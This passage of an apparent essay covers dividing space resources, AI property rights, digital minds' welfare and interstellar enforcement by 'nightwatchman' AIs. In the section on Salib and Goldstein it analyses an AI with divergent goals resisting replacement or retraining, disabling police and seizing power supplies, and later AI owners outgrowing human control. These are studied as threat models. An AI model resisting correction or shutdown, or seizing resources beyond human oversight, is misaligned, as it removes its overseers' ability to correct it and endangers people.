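Countries may already have reason to compete in this way. A November 2026 podcast in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, discusses how SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, which might shape a bargain with China even without a space race. According to an abstract in Forethought's *Our research*, growth in space has only about a 5% chance of giving the first mover a decisive advantage, but about an 85% chance of giving it a large lead from which others could recover. Even a temporary lead would be valuable if it lasted until the negotiations.

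Expiry dates cause the same problem. If an agreement ends after 20 years, both sides will spend its last years building up strength, and whoever is ahead will get better terms. Fixing every share permanently would avoid this but would prevent the parties from changing their minds.

Governments could instead fix only minimum shares now. The table uses the earlier example of a prize of a billion units, with even odds of winning and logarithmic values. In the middle two rows, the winner gets everything that isn't guaranteed to the loser.

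| Agreement between the two sides | Score for each side |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| At least 1% each | 8.0 |
| At least 20% each | 8.6 |
| Exactly half each | 8.7 |

Guaranteeing each side at least 20% gives both nearly as much security as an equal split, and leaves the winner with less to gain by breaking the agreement. The other 60% needn't go to the winner. Governments could hold it back for other countries and for people not yet born, much as AI 2040 would release resources in stages. They could also postpone decisions about what owners may do with their shares. In the discussion of finm's post, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles and trusting wiser people to apply them fairly later.

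A government that wanted as large a share as possible would still race if it expected the strongest party to get most of the undecided 60%. The first agreement would therefore have to include a procedure for dividing that 60% that gave no extra weight to military or industrial strength.

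## AI systems as owners

An AI system could own resources itself, rather than only manage them for a company or a government. At first it might own a bank account that pays for computing time nobody else can take away, and later an asteroid or a star. Three separate arguments support allowing this: humans would be safer, AI systems may earn what they produce, and some of them might benefit from resources far more than people do. An AI system could qualify on one ground and fail on the others. A powerful system with no feelings would matter for human safety, even though nothing could be good or bad for it. If a system were conscious but threatened nobody, it would have a claim only for its own sake.

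### Why each side would attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, make the fullest safety argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider AI that is roughly as capable as people, can plan ahead, and has some goals its makers don't share. Such AI might win or lose a fight with humanity.

The company that built such a system owns it and may change or delete it. If the system shares 40% of the company's goals, the company would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. Being replaced would stop the system from achieving its own goals, so it has a reason to resist. The police and the government would help the company, so the system has a reason to disable them too. In Salib and Goldstein's game, each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. For the humans, attacking includes switching the AI off or retraining it. The first number in each pair is the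 humans' result.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If it doesn't, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. Attacking is therefore better for them either way, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

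The numbers are invented, but their order depends on three assumptions: the winner takes whatever survives the fight, fighting destroys resources, and attacking is better than being attacked. The last assumption fits an AI in a data centre, where somebody else controls the power supply. It may not hold between distant settlements if defenders have the advantage in space.

Some obvious remedies fail in this game. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be deleted. Humans could promise never to switch it off, but their incentive to break the promise would grow as better replacements appeared, so the AI would expect them to break it. A contract not to fight would also fail, because after a fight no court would remain to enforce it for the loser.

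### What contracts would change

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three ordinary legal rights: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue anyone who damages them or their property. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 3 from a completed deal and 1 if there is no deal. Without courts, a party that took the goods and refused to pay would get 5 and leave the other with nothing. When a court can make the cheater pay damages, cheating yields only 2, so both sides keep their promises.

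A gain of 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends the game, while deals can continue. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, and the choice looks like this:

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans trade | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

An AI needs property rights to benefit from a deal, because otherwise its owner could take the payment. The right to sue matters because an offer from someone who could delete the AI without penalty would be a threat. The online essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that rights would give AI systems less reason to deceive people.

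Salib and Goldstein do not discount later deals, and say that doing so would generally just mean more deals were needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each deal is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only when d is below 0.06%. With a deal every day, the AI could discount the future by about 20% a year and still prefer to trade, but with one deal a year, even a 0.1% discount would make attacking more attractive. An AI that expected humans to cancel its rights, or to run out of things to sell, would discount future deals heavily.

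Mutual attack is also a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. If a lifetime of trade is worth 5,001, a side does better by trading only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other will trade too. That threshold falls to 17% if a lifetime of trade is worth 10,000, and to about 2% if it is worth 50,000. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing the AI what humans intend to do.

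This argument reasonably supports letting an AI keep what it earns from willing customers, but not letting it claim an asteroid that nobody sold to it. Salib and Goldstein would also forbid AI systems from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving their own abilities without human oversight, because an AI that became strong enough would no longer need to trade. Controlling most of the Sun's output would make an AI stronger than almost any weapon could, so the same reasoning supports a ban on unlimited claims in space.

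### Whether humans would have anything to sell

The peace lasts only while trade is worth more than conquest. Salib and Goldstein think AI might keep buying human labour even after it can do every job better. In their example, Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty takes a full hour but charges $300, so Alice hires Betty. Similarly, an AI that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't run on chips.

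Humans can't live without energy. If an AI is short of energy, it could make better use of every watt that goes to a human worker. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

This matters more in space than on Earth. It is disputed whether matter or energy would run short first there. If energy does, the labour argument fails just when the largest holdings are at stake. Supporting humans would take little energy, since they now use less than a ten-trillionth of the Sun's output. But an AI that controlled most of that output would have almost nothing to buy from them. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights make no difference to an AI that can easily defeat humanity and needs nothing from it.

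### The fear of being robbed next

Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, thinks property could protect people who do no useful work. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 American states don't take everything in Alaska, worth roughly $1 trillion, when they could change the law and would win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would then worry about being next, and would stop working and investing. He thinks AI systems would have a similar reason not to rob humans if they owned property under the same law.

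Guive Assadi's historical example is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80%, according to AXRP's 2026 podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the confiscations don't explain the whole collapse.

Assadi would let AI systems own property if their desires persist from one situation to another, which gives them fairly consistent goals. He doesn't want present chatbots to own property. The systems that qualify could refuse work, demand wages, make contracts and own shares, bonds or land. Humans could own anything except the AI systems.

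The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that AI systems could distinguish between those who still produce something and those who don't, and rob only the second group. Assadi replied that technology would keep advancing, so today's best systems would one day be obsolete too. A system that hoped to keep its savings once obsolete would not want to set a precedent that those who no longer produce anything lose everything they own. This answer is weaker if AI systems can upgrade themselves forever, though Assadi suggested that humans might then be able to upgrade too.

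The argument also depends on there being many AI systems that don't fully trust one another. Assadi considers three ways humans could lose their property: one system might own everything, systems with superhuman skill at cooperation might recognise only each other's property, or AI systems might recognise only AI property. He thinks all three are unlikely if many different systems arrive gradually, and he puts the chance of a sudden software-driven takeoff at 5–10%. He accepts that things went very differently in Tasmania, where a far more powerful society destroyed a small, isolated one.

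Companies might not build AI that could keep its wages. Assadi expects them to train systems that choose to repay their makers, which would give companies a commercial reason to work out how to align AI with human wishes. Filan pointed out that a company able to do this could probably train a system to do whatever the company wanted, in which case the property rights would add little to human safety. Assadi answered that the values of later systems might drift from those of the first ones, and people would then need the protection of property rights.

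The fear of being robbed next may protect property on Earth, but it can protect only what somebody already owns. If AI systems reached every unclaimed star first, they would rob nobody and set no dangerous precedent, like Carlsmith's law-abiding paperclip lovers. Assadi's argument would protect a human share of space only if people held recognised titles there before AI systems became much stronger than humans.

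### Whether an AI's work is its own

If an AI running a company's mining machines owned its labour, any property claim its work created might belong to the AI. Whether it owns its labour depends on why labour deserves credit.

One common reason for granting property rights is that labour adds value. An AI that designs a solar collector adds as much value as an engineer who produces the same design, but a plough also adds value, and that doesn't make it the owner of the wheat. Another reason, which Nozick considered, is that work is often unpleasant, but a system that feels nothing makes no sacrifice by working. Van der Vossen's reason, that people need secure control over things to pursue their own projects, fits AI better. A system with long-term goals would need energy and compute to achieve them, although it is hard to see why people should respect its goals if it can't be harmed.

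Locke argued that people can acquire property through their labour because each person owns herself and therefore her labour. Making something does not always confer ownership of it. Parents make children, partly out of food they have bought, but do not own them. A company that made an AI could therefore claim to own it and its labour on that basis only if an AI is the kind of thing that can be owned.

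In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke described persons as intelligent agents "capable of a law, and happiness, and misery". This phrase covers both accountability and consciousness. He also thought a person must be able to recognise itself as the same being over time. The law doesn't require every owner to meet all these conditions. Companies own property without being conscious, and a baby can inherit a house even though she has no plans for it and no court would hold her responsible for it.

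These examples support AI ownership less than they seem to, because in both cases the property benefits people. A company's property serves its shareholders, and guardians look after the baby's house for the adult she will become. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Hoel and Aguirre distinguish the two cases and argue that rights like a human's require a single stream of experience that lasts over time and can be good or bad for whoever has it. They think present neural networks are unlikely to have any experience, and that the swarms of agents now in use would have the wrong kind even if they had some. In a survey of 582 AI researchers, cited in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), the median estimate was a 25–30% chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade.

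Consciousness therefore matters to whether taking an AI's property would wrong the AI, but much less to making AI behave. A fine can deter any system with lasting goals that the money would help it achieve, so both safety arguments require such goals but not feelings. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) makes a similar point and suggests that a judge could bar a lawbreaking AI from using compute.

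Accountability also requires a way to identify the owner. An AI facing a fine could copy itself, give the copy its money and delete the original. Salib and Goldstein do not settle how to count AI systems, but they suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best treated as one actor. A public register would have to link such copies, and courts would have to decide when they have become different enough to count as separate owners.

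Even an AI that passed every test would have no better claim to a whole star than a company has. On this argument, the AI could claim wages, and perhaps the machines it built from material it was free to use. Its claim would mostly weaken the company's, because the company could no longer base its claim on the AI's work.

### Minds that gain more from each watt

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss AI systems and simulated people that might get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. Such minds could live on fewer resources, think faster, feel more intense pleasure and never grow bored with it. Lower energy use alone could make a large difference. The average person now uses well over 1,000 watts, including heating and transport, which is enough to run more than 50 digital minds that each need as much power as a human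 brain.

A rule of best use gives each resource to whoever would benefit most from it. Suppose that doubling a mind's resources always does it the same amount of good, however much it already has, and that this is ten times as much good for a digital mind as for a human. Total well-being is then greatest when each group's share is proportional to its numbers multiplied by the good that a doubling does each member. With 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital minds, the human share would be

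8 billion ÷ (8 billion + 10 × 8 trillion) ≈ 0.01%.

If extra resources never became less useful to a mind as it acquired more, the digital minds would get everything, even if they benefited only slightly more than humans.

Whether 0.01% is a disaster depends on what people are dividing.

| Resource divided | Each person's part of a 0.01% human share |
|---|---|
| The energy humans use today | Less than 1 watt |
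| The Sun's output | 5 × 10¹² watts |
| The reachable galaxies | About 25 million stars |

The first would kill everyone, since a person needs about 100 watts of food. The second would give each person more than a billion times as much power as the average person uses today. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar comparison for minds they call super-beneficiaries. If these minds received 99.99% of a very rich future, total well-being would be almost as high as if they received everything. Shulman and Bostrom think this split might also be more than 90% as desirable, from an ordinary human point of view, as giving everything to humans.

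Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being who gains so much from other people's sacrifices that maximising total well-being would mean sacrificing everyone to it. Anyone who thinks people have a right to their lives and homes will reject a rule that could take those away. This objection is much weaker when the rule is used to divide galaxies that nobody owns or needs.

Giving resources to whoever can make the best use of them has practical problems. Hume thought that people would never agree on who that was, and they are unlikely to agree about minds whose feelings nobody can measure. A company could train its systems to report enormous joy and then demand resources on their behalf. The rule would also reward whoever created the most minds, as would giving every copy an equal share. Hoel and Aguirre would avoid the problem by designing AI with as little capacity for consciousness as possible.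 That would prevent suffering and false claims, but someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would regard it as a great loss.

The welfare argument also doesn't show that the minds should own anything, because it is only about who benefits. A mind that would benefit greatly from a star's energy might manage the star badly or give it away. A powerful AI with no feelings might be a very competent owner, even though it wouldn't benefit from owning anything.

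### Owners who never need to spend

AI systems could legally end up owning nearly everything. Suppose they start with 1% of all wealth, and humans and AI systems both earn 10% a year on what they own. If humans spend three-tenths of their earnings on living and AI systems reinvest everything, the AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 166 years and 99% after 332. In a faster economy it could take much less time. AI systems would not have to be better investors than humans, and they could wait centuries for a return because they would not have to die or raise children.

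A reader raised this worry with the two authors in an online discussion, *AI rights for human safety*. They replied that much depends on whether humans keep an advantage in producing something, and mentioned cost disease. As some goods become cheaper to make, they tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while work whose productivity grows more slowly takes up more of it. Manufacturing's share of the economy, for example, fell as factories became more productive in the twentieth century. Human services could benefit in the same way, as long as somebody who owns a lot wants them, but AI owners might not.

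Rights might also help an AI system become strong enough to ignore them. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, but they think conflict would come sooner without rights, and that rights would at worst postpone it. They would rather grant rights too early than too late, because people could unite to withdraw them after a frightening incident. Withdrawing them seems much less likely once the AI's property is spread around the Sun, because a court has no way to repossess a million solar collectors that build their own replacements.

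### Who would answer for the harm

Legal personhood for AI could also make it harder to hold people responsible. AI Frontiers acknowledges this risk, although it opposes the current bans. It argues that any law granting personhood should give companies a reason to take responsibility for the harm their AI does.

Without such a law, a mining company might hand its most dangerous work to an AI owner with $1 million in assets. If the AI then caused $1 billion of damage, the victims could recover a tenth of a cent for every dollar they lost, and the company could say it was only a customer.

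AI Frontiers also describes the opposite danger. If an independent AI causes harm that nobody could have foreseen, it may be impossible to show that any person was at fault, and if the AI owns nothing, the victims have nothing to claim. Ownership by AI obscures responsibility only if it replaces the responsibility of people, so the law could solve both problems fairly simply by making developers liable regardless of fault and also requiring any AI that owns property to carry insurance.

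### The law in 2026

American law doesn't recognise AI systems as persons with rights or duties of their own, so they can't own anything. Idaho banned AI personhood in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and AI Frontiers listed Tennessee with them in September 2026. By then legislators had introduced similar bills in 12 states. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March.

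*Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), a law recorded in AGORA, forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. A challenge to it from the Nonhuman Rights Project was pending in June 2026. The Regulatory Review reports that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's definitions and its list of 11 kinds of non-person. Washington's bill lists AI alongside weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects, so it would deny rights to both an asteroid and an AI that mined it.

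As first introduced, Ohio's H.B. 469 would bar AI systems from owning property, holding a leading position in a business or bearing liability, according to Strohacker (2025) in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. Its sponsor wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed", not a machine that somebody hid behind, according to Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). A Kentucky legislator announced a bill with a similar aim in September 2026, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

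The laws do little for now, because they forbid something no court has granted. They may also miss the easiest route to AI ownership, which is through a company. AI Frontiers notes that the bans don't address whether something that isn't a person may run a company. Hoel and Aguirre report that Delaware is exploring a business entity, similar to a single-member limited liability company, that an AI agent would run entirely. The entity would own the property, and the AI would decide what to do with it. If the entity counted as an American company, it could presumably claim metal from an asteroid under the 2015 Act. Hoel and Aguirre warn that machine-only corporations would put people on a slippery slope to losing power, and they want humans to keep control of every AI system.

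None of the bans has an expiry date. The Regulatory Review proposes that such laws lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them. AI Frontiers prefers narrow bans, such as those on AI voting or AI access to bank accounts and the stock market. A ban on AI systems claiming unowned resources would be narrow in this sense, and would still allow the safety arguments to be tested with ordinary contracts on Earth.

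### Partial ownership

An AI could benefit from property without controlling it. American states let people leave money in trust for a pet, with a human trustee who spends it on the pet's care. A trustee could also hold compute or energy for an AI system and use it for the system's goals. This fits the welfare argument well, because the AI can benefit without owning anything. It fits the safety argument less well, because the AI would have to believe that human trustees and judges would keep their word even when doing so was against their interests. Naming several trustees in different countries, and letting the AI sue them, might make that easier to believe.

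Assadi suggests another compromise, in which the company that trained an AI receives only part of the AI's earnings. The company could recover its costs, and the AI would still have something to lose.

A cap on what AI systems may own would prevent them from slowly acquiring everything. It would have to cover all copies of a system together, and any companies they ran. But a cap that is too low would bring back the conflict it was meant to prevent. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an AI that could never earn more than 3,000 from trade would again do better by attacking and taking 5,000. A cap set as a percentage of the total would leave the AI more to gain from growth than a fixed cap would.

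Humans could instead reserve a share for themselves and let AI systems compete for the rest. A smaller share would be less tempting to steal. Suppose that humans hold a fraction h of all resources, and that AI systems hold everything else and value resources linearly. Robbing humans would raise the AI systems' holdings from 1 − h to 1, so they would do it only if they thought the chance of ruining themselves was less than h. Deterring them would take a perceived 50% chance of ruin if humans held half of all resources, but only a one in 10,000 chance if humans held 0.01%. The fear of being next, which Assadi describes, could easily make AI systems see that much risk.

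The same result shows why people shouldn't rely on deterrence to protect a very large claim. The result also assumes that AI systems care about their joint holdings and that taking a little at a time would alarm someone. A reserved share would also have to be impossible to sell, or humans would gradually trade it away.

The most valuable reserve would be Earth and the sunlight that reaches it. A rule against shading the planet or taking it apart would protect what people need to stay alive, and it would barely limit AI owners because Earth receives so little of the Sun's output. Beyond that reserve, AI systems could lease sites and energy for fixed terms, which would let them trade and pursue their goals while people learned whether the arrangement was safe. The leases would need to be long enough to give AI systems a reason to respect them, and the systems would have to return each site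 when its lease ended.

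## Enforcing a division across interstellar distances

An AI system that leased a star for a thousand years might refuse to leave when the lease ended, and a landlord on Earth could do very little about it. An owner who loses control of her factory can call the police, but a right to a distant star is useful only if somebody near the star is able and willing to enforce it.

### How long an answer would take

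Suppose someone seizes a star in Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away. Nobody here could see this for 2.5 million years. Any response, even a beam of light, would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, so whoever seized the star would keep it for at least five million years.

| Where the violation happens | Distance from Earth | Earliest answer from Earth |
|---|---|---|
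| Near Neptune | About 4 light hours | 8 hours |
| The nearest star after the Sun | 4.25 light years | 8.5 years |
| The far side of the Milky Way | About 75,000 light years | 150,000 years |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million light years | 5 million years |

Forethought notes that past empires held together when messages took up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to even the nearest star takes 17 times as long.

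In most reachable galaxies, a response from Earth to a violation could never arrive. Policing a galaxy from Earth takes three trips: a probe goes out to settle it, news of a violation comes back, and the response goes out. Light leaving now can never travel farther than 16.5 billion light years, measured in today's distances. All three trips must fit within that limit, so the galaxy must be less than 5.5 billion light years away. At most (1/3)³, or 1/27, of the reachable galaxies are that close, which is about 740 million of the 20 billion.

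Delay also undermines contracts. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to run blissful minds on some of his computers, and Andy in Andromeda agrees to run copies of Earl in return. From outside, a computer running copies of Earl looks much like any other. Even if Earl could tell the difference, he would keep his side of the deal for millions of years before learning that Andy had cheated.

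### Whether owners could defend themselves

Owners would have less need of police if space is defence-dominant, meaning that holding a place takes far fewer resources than conquering it. In a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin goes through an AI researcher's analysis of a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each using all its stars. The attacker might focus 10³⁵ watts of laser light on one planet, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a millisecond (Wiblin says a few microseconds, but that doesn't match his figures). The defender would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than light.

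*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of the same analysis, objects that the beam would spread out too much on the way. The radius of the spot it makes is

r = 1.22 λL / D,

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the array of lasers. With infrared light of one micrometre, an array 1,000 kilometres wide in Andromeda would light up a spot here with a radius of 29 million kilometres. Shrinking that radius to 300 kilometres would take an array about 100 million kilometres wide, two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The critique's own figure is at least a thousand times larger, which doesn't follow from its formula at this wavelength. An array the size of a Dyson swarm could therefore be wide enough, if its parts stayed aligned to within a fraction of a wavelength.

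Aiming is harder, because the attacker sees a target where it was 2.5 million years ago and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a space habitat changes its speed by one metre per second, after five million years it will be 160 billion kilometres from where the attacker expected it. The attacker could widen the beam to cover every place the habitat might be, but that would weaken it. The table gives the widened beam's strength as a multiple of sunlight near the Earth.

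| Attacker | Age of the aim when the beam lands | Target changes speed by 1 metre per second | Target changes speed by 1 kilometre per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star like the Sun, 10 light years away | 20 years | 225,000 | 0.22 |
| Andromeda, using 10³⁵ watts | 5 million years | 940 | 0.001 |

A habitat that can manage one kilometre per second, about a thirtieth of the Earth's orbital speed, would be fairly safe from either attacker. But stars can't dodge, and solar collectors have to stay near them. Wiblin describes a defence in which the hydrogen is pulled out of the stars and divided among billions of habitats on randomly changing orbits. An owner who left her star shining would have to accept that her collectors were easy to hit.

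Attackers could also throw projectiles. At 90% of light speed, one kilogram carries as much energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT, and a projectile can steer towards a moving target. Because the projectile is slower than light, a defender who saw it launched from Andromeda would have about 280,000 years to prepare, but only about a year if it came from a star ten light years away. Wiblin argues that pushing a projectile slightly off course takes little energy. The critique disagrees, estimating that deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules. Even that figure favours a defender who spots the projectile early, since it is only about a millionth of the energy the attacker put into the projectile, and the Sun gives off as much in less than a microsecond. Without distant outposts, a defender who spots a projectile one light hour away would have less than seven minutes to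 respond, because its light takes 60 minutes to reach her and the projectile takes 67. She might also face millions of projectiles at once.

A beam or projectile can destroy a star's collectors, but an attacker who wants the star itself has to travel there and stop. Wiblin expects an invasion fleet's engines to be visible for thousands of years as it slows down. According to the critique, ships could brake with magnetic sails instead, without carrying fuel to slow down, though the sails would glow too. With either method, the invaders would face the industry of a whole galaxy with only what they had brought.

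Wiblin and the critique both conclude that defence probably has the advantage between galaxies of equal strength. The critique adds that assuming equal strength makes the argument circular, and property holdings may be very unequal. If conquering a galaxy takes 100 times the resources its owner can devote to defence, she is safe from someone with ten galaxies but not from someone who has bought a million. Conquest might use up more resources than the galaxy was worth, but that wouldn't stop a buyer who wanted control for its own sake. Defence also has less of an advantage between neighbouring stars, where an attacker's targeting information is only a few years out of date, so someone with ten stars scattered around the Milky Way would be less secure than someone who owns a whole galaxy.

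### Whether neighbours would punish a thief

An owner who can't defend herself might hope that her neighbours would punish the attacker. Nautilus, a science magazine, suggests that neighbouring civilisations might see an act of aggression and join the battle. They would have good reason to join if they expected to be attacked next.

Forethought thinks a thief's neighbours would more likely strengthen their own defences than punish the thief. Suppose that punishment takes 10 units of resources and makes each of ten neighbours safer by an amount worth 3 units. Together they would gain 30 units, but a neighbour who acted alone would spend 10 to gain 3. Each would rather leave the job to someone else, and neighbours in different galaxies could spend millions of years negotiating how much each should contribute. Defence dominance makes punishment even harder, because a thief who has had time to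 build defences is as difficult to dislodge as a rightful owner.

Such a late punishment would also deter hardly anyone. If a thief cares even 0.001% less about each successive year, a punishment five million years away would matter to them about 2 × 10⁻²² times as much as an immediate one. Between stars ten light years apart, the delay would barely matter. Neighbours might therefore enforce a division within a small group of stars, though not between galaxies.

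An owner could do some of the worst harm without attacking anyone. A cruel owner could create enormous numbers of suffering minds in a galaxy that nobody else could enter. Physicists also don't know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, someone might be able to tip a small region into a more stable one, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. This process is called vacuum decay, and Forethought cites an estimate of about 25% that people could trigger it on purpose. No neighbour could punish whoever did so. If each of 20 billion galaxies had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a disaster like these, we should expect about 20 disasters.

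### An enforcer on board

In August 2026 Forethought proposed that every probe sent to settle space carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that enforces a short universal code. The code would forbid seizing other people's property, destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering. The name comes from Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and their property and enforces contracts. A supplement to the AI 2040 plan mentions the idea in passing, and Forethought notes that other people had suggested similar schemes.

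The scheme starts by barring any probe from leaving the solar system without a nightwatchman. Forethought would exempt very slow probes and those that can't copy themselves, but nobody yet knows at what point a probe becomes dangerous. This requirement might delay settlement while people decide on the code and learn what technology makes possible.

Sending nightwatchmen after the settlers would not work, because the settlers might outrun or overpower them. If an unauthorised probe left at 99% of light speed and a pursuer followed a year later at 99.5%, the pursuer would need about 200 years to catch up. By then, the probe could have stopped at any of tens of thousands of stars. Somebody would therefore have to control every launch site around the Sun before the first capable probe was ready, which may be the hardest part of the scheme.

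On arrival, the nightwatchman would have to be stronger than anyone else in the new colony and remain so. It would monitor the growth of industry and check that each new superintelligence either shared its aims or couldn't interfere with it. It or a delegate would also inspect how people used compute, because a computer running suffering minds might look ordinary from outside.

The colony could send out its own probes only if each carried a copy of the nightwatchman, so the code would spread as far as the settlers did. Probes would also have to obey rules against wasteful racing, such as a cap on the fuel burned per kilogram of probe. The cap would hold only if every colony enforced it, since probes from a colony that broke it would overtake the rest.

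People could also choose to have nightwatchmen enforce their contracts. One in Andromeda could check from the first day that Andy was running copies of Earl, and one near the Sun could check on Earl, so neither would have to wait millions of years to learn whether the other was cheating. Forethought suggests more tentatively that nightwatchmen could collect taxes for things that benefit everyone, such as defence against aliens.

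Finally, nightwatchmen would accept updates from a legitimate authority, perhaps after a vote by everyone. A vote across the Milky Way would take about 225,000 years, because the question must go out, the votes come back and the result go out again. Galaxies more than 5.5 billion light years away could never take part. An update that left Earth a billion years from now would never reach about a sixth of the galaxies within range today. The most remote colonies would therefore live permanently under something close to the code they left with.

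### Bad rules, shared flaws and surveillance

Forethought's first worry is that people might lock in a bad code. A code that forbade too much could prevent moral progress for billions of years, while one that forbade too little, or was too easy to change, would let dangerous people get round it. Forethought therefore wants long reflection before anyone settles a final version. A reader of Forethought's proposal suggested experimenting instead, by increasing everyone's resources tenfold within the solar system, seeing what goes wrong, and repeating. On Ord's figures, it would take about 13 such steps to go from present energy use to the Sun's whole output. People could correct most mistakes within hours or days, but they would learn little about how colonies behave when nobody can reach them.

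Nightwatchmen would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and all time, to be far below one. If each galaxy had one nightwatchman and they failed independently, each would need a less than one in two trillion chance of ever failing to keep the expected number to 0.01. But copies of the same software wouldn't fail independently, because they would share flaws.

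Using several designs would help with some dangers and make others worse. Suppose that each design has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw. With a single design, there is a 1% chance that every nightwatchman fails. With 100 designs, the chance that at least one is flawed is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

but each flaw affects only a hundredth of the galaxies. Cruelty stays where it happens, so many designs would lose the same amount on average and almost never lose everything. Vacuum decay spreads, so one failure could be enough, and a single design would be much safer.

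The surveillance might have to cover every large industrial site in each star system. Forethought would make it strict only where the stakes are high enough, so it could miss some tax evasion but would have to stop every experiment that might destroy the universe. Nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once the expansion of space had separated the galaxies for good, because a disaster in one could no longer spread to the others. Forethought admits that this would leave nobody to prevent suffering. This option also wouldn't work for the Milky Way and Andromeda, because gravity will keep them together.

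Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It hopes backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will eventually provide those guarantees. A proof can show that a program follows its specification, but not that the specification captures what people meant. "No probe leaves without a copy" is fairly easy to specify, while "astronomical suffering" is as hard to define as the torture that AI 2040 would ban. The launch checks might therefore meet Forethought's condition long before the ban on suffering does. A nightwatchman limited to those checks would also be less dangerous than one that had to judge how everybody lived.

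### Which rules depend most on enforcement

The proposed ways of dividing space differ greatly in how much anyone would have to enforce far from Earth.

| Rule | What someone must enforce | Could owners do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| First possession | Respect for whoever is already there | Mostly, if defence is easy |
| Auctions or equal shares, with no later conditions | That nobody takes a galaxy before its owner gets there | Only if they launch early |
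| Limits on selling shares or on the size of holdings | Every later transfer | No |
| Leases, royalties and yearly taxes | Payment, and departure when a lease ends | No |
| Bans on torture and reckless experiments | What owners do at home | No |

Without an enforcer, any division turns into first possession, where whoever arrives first keeps the resources. Suppose that a woman receives two galaxies in an equal division and waits a thousand years before sending a probe. If a trespasser launches a probe there at once, he will have about a thousand years to build defences before hers arrives, and her title will not help her. An enforcer aboard the trespasser's probe, called a nightwatchman, would have stopped it from settling there.

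Leases and taxes depend most on enforcement, because the authority has to keep collecting for as long as the arrangement lasts. A single payment before launch avoids most of that enforcement. An equal division also needs much less of it if every owner's probe leaves on the same day. Protecting the Earth and its sunlight is easier than enforcing any of these arrangements, since the police would be only minutes or hours away.

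### Who writes the code

Whoever writes the nightwatchmen's code might have more control over space than any owner, because the code determines what counts as property, which uses are forbidden and who may change the rules. If the code diverted 10% of every galaxy's energy to purposes its writers chose, they would control the energy of two billion galaxies, while a person with an equal share of the galaxies would own 2.5.

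The people who write a constitution could in effect keep that control after they die. Forethought describes how AI could preserve a constitution indefinitely. Its makers would train an AI to enforce the text, give it the power to do so and store copies in many places. Whenever later versions might have drifted from their purpose, someone could reload the original and consult it, much as if American judges could ask James Madison what he meant.

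A group wouldn't need a secure hold on power at the outset to gain lasting control. Forethought points out that leaders who are sure of ten years in office could use them to secure another twenty, and use those to secure another forty. A government or company that controlled all launches from the solar system, even briefly, could put its own code on the first probes without anyone else's agreement. Owners would then hold their galaxies only on the terms set by that code, and if the code allowed no appeal, they could never vote to change those terms.

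Whoever writes the code would have less power if they could not amend it, had to publish every rule before launch, and had to let rival governments inspect each nightwatchman. Those governments would have to insist on these terms while each of them could still stop the others' probes from leaving.
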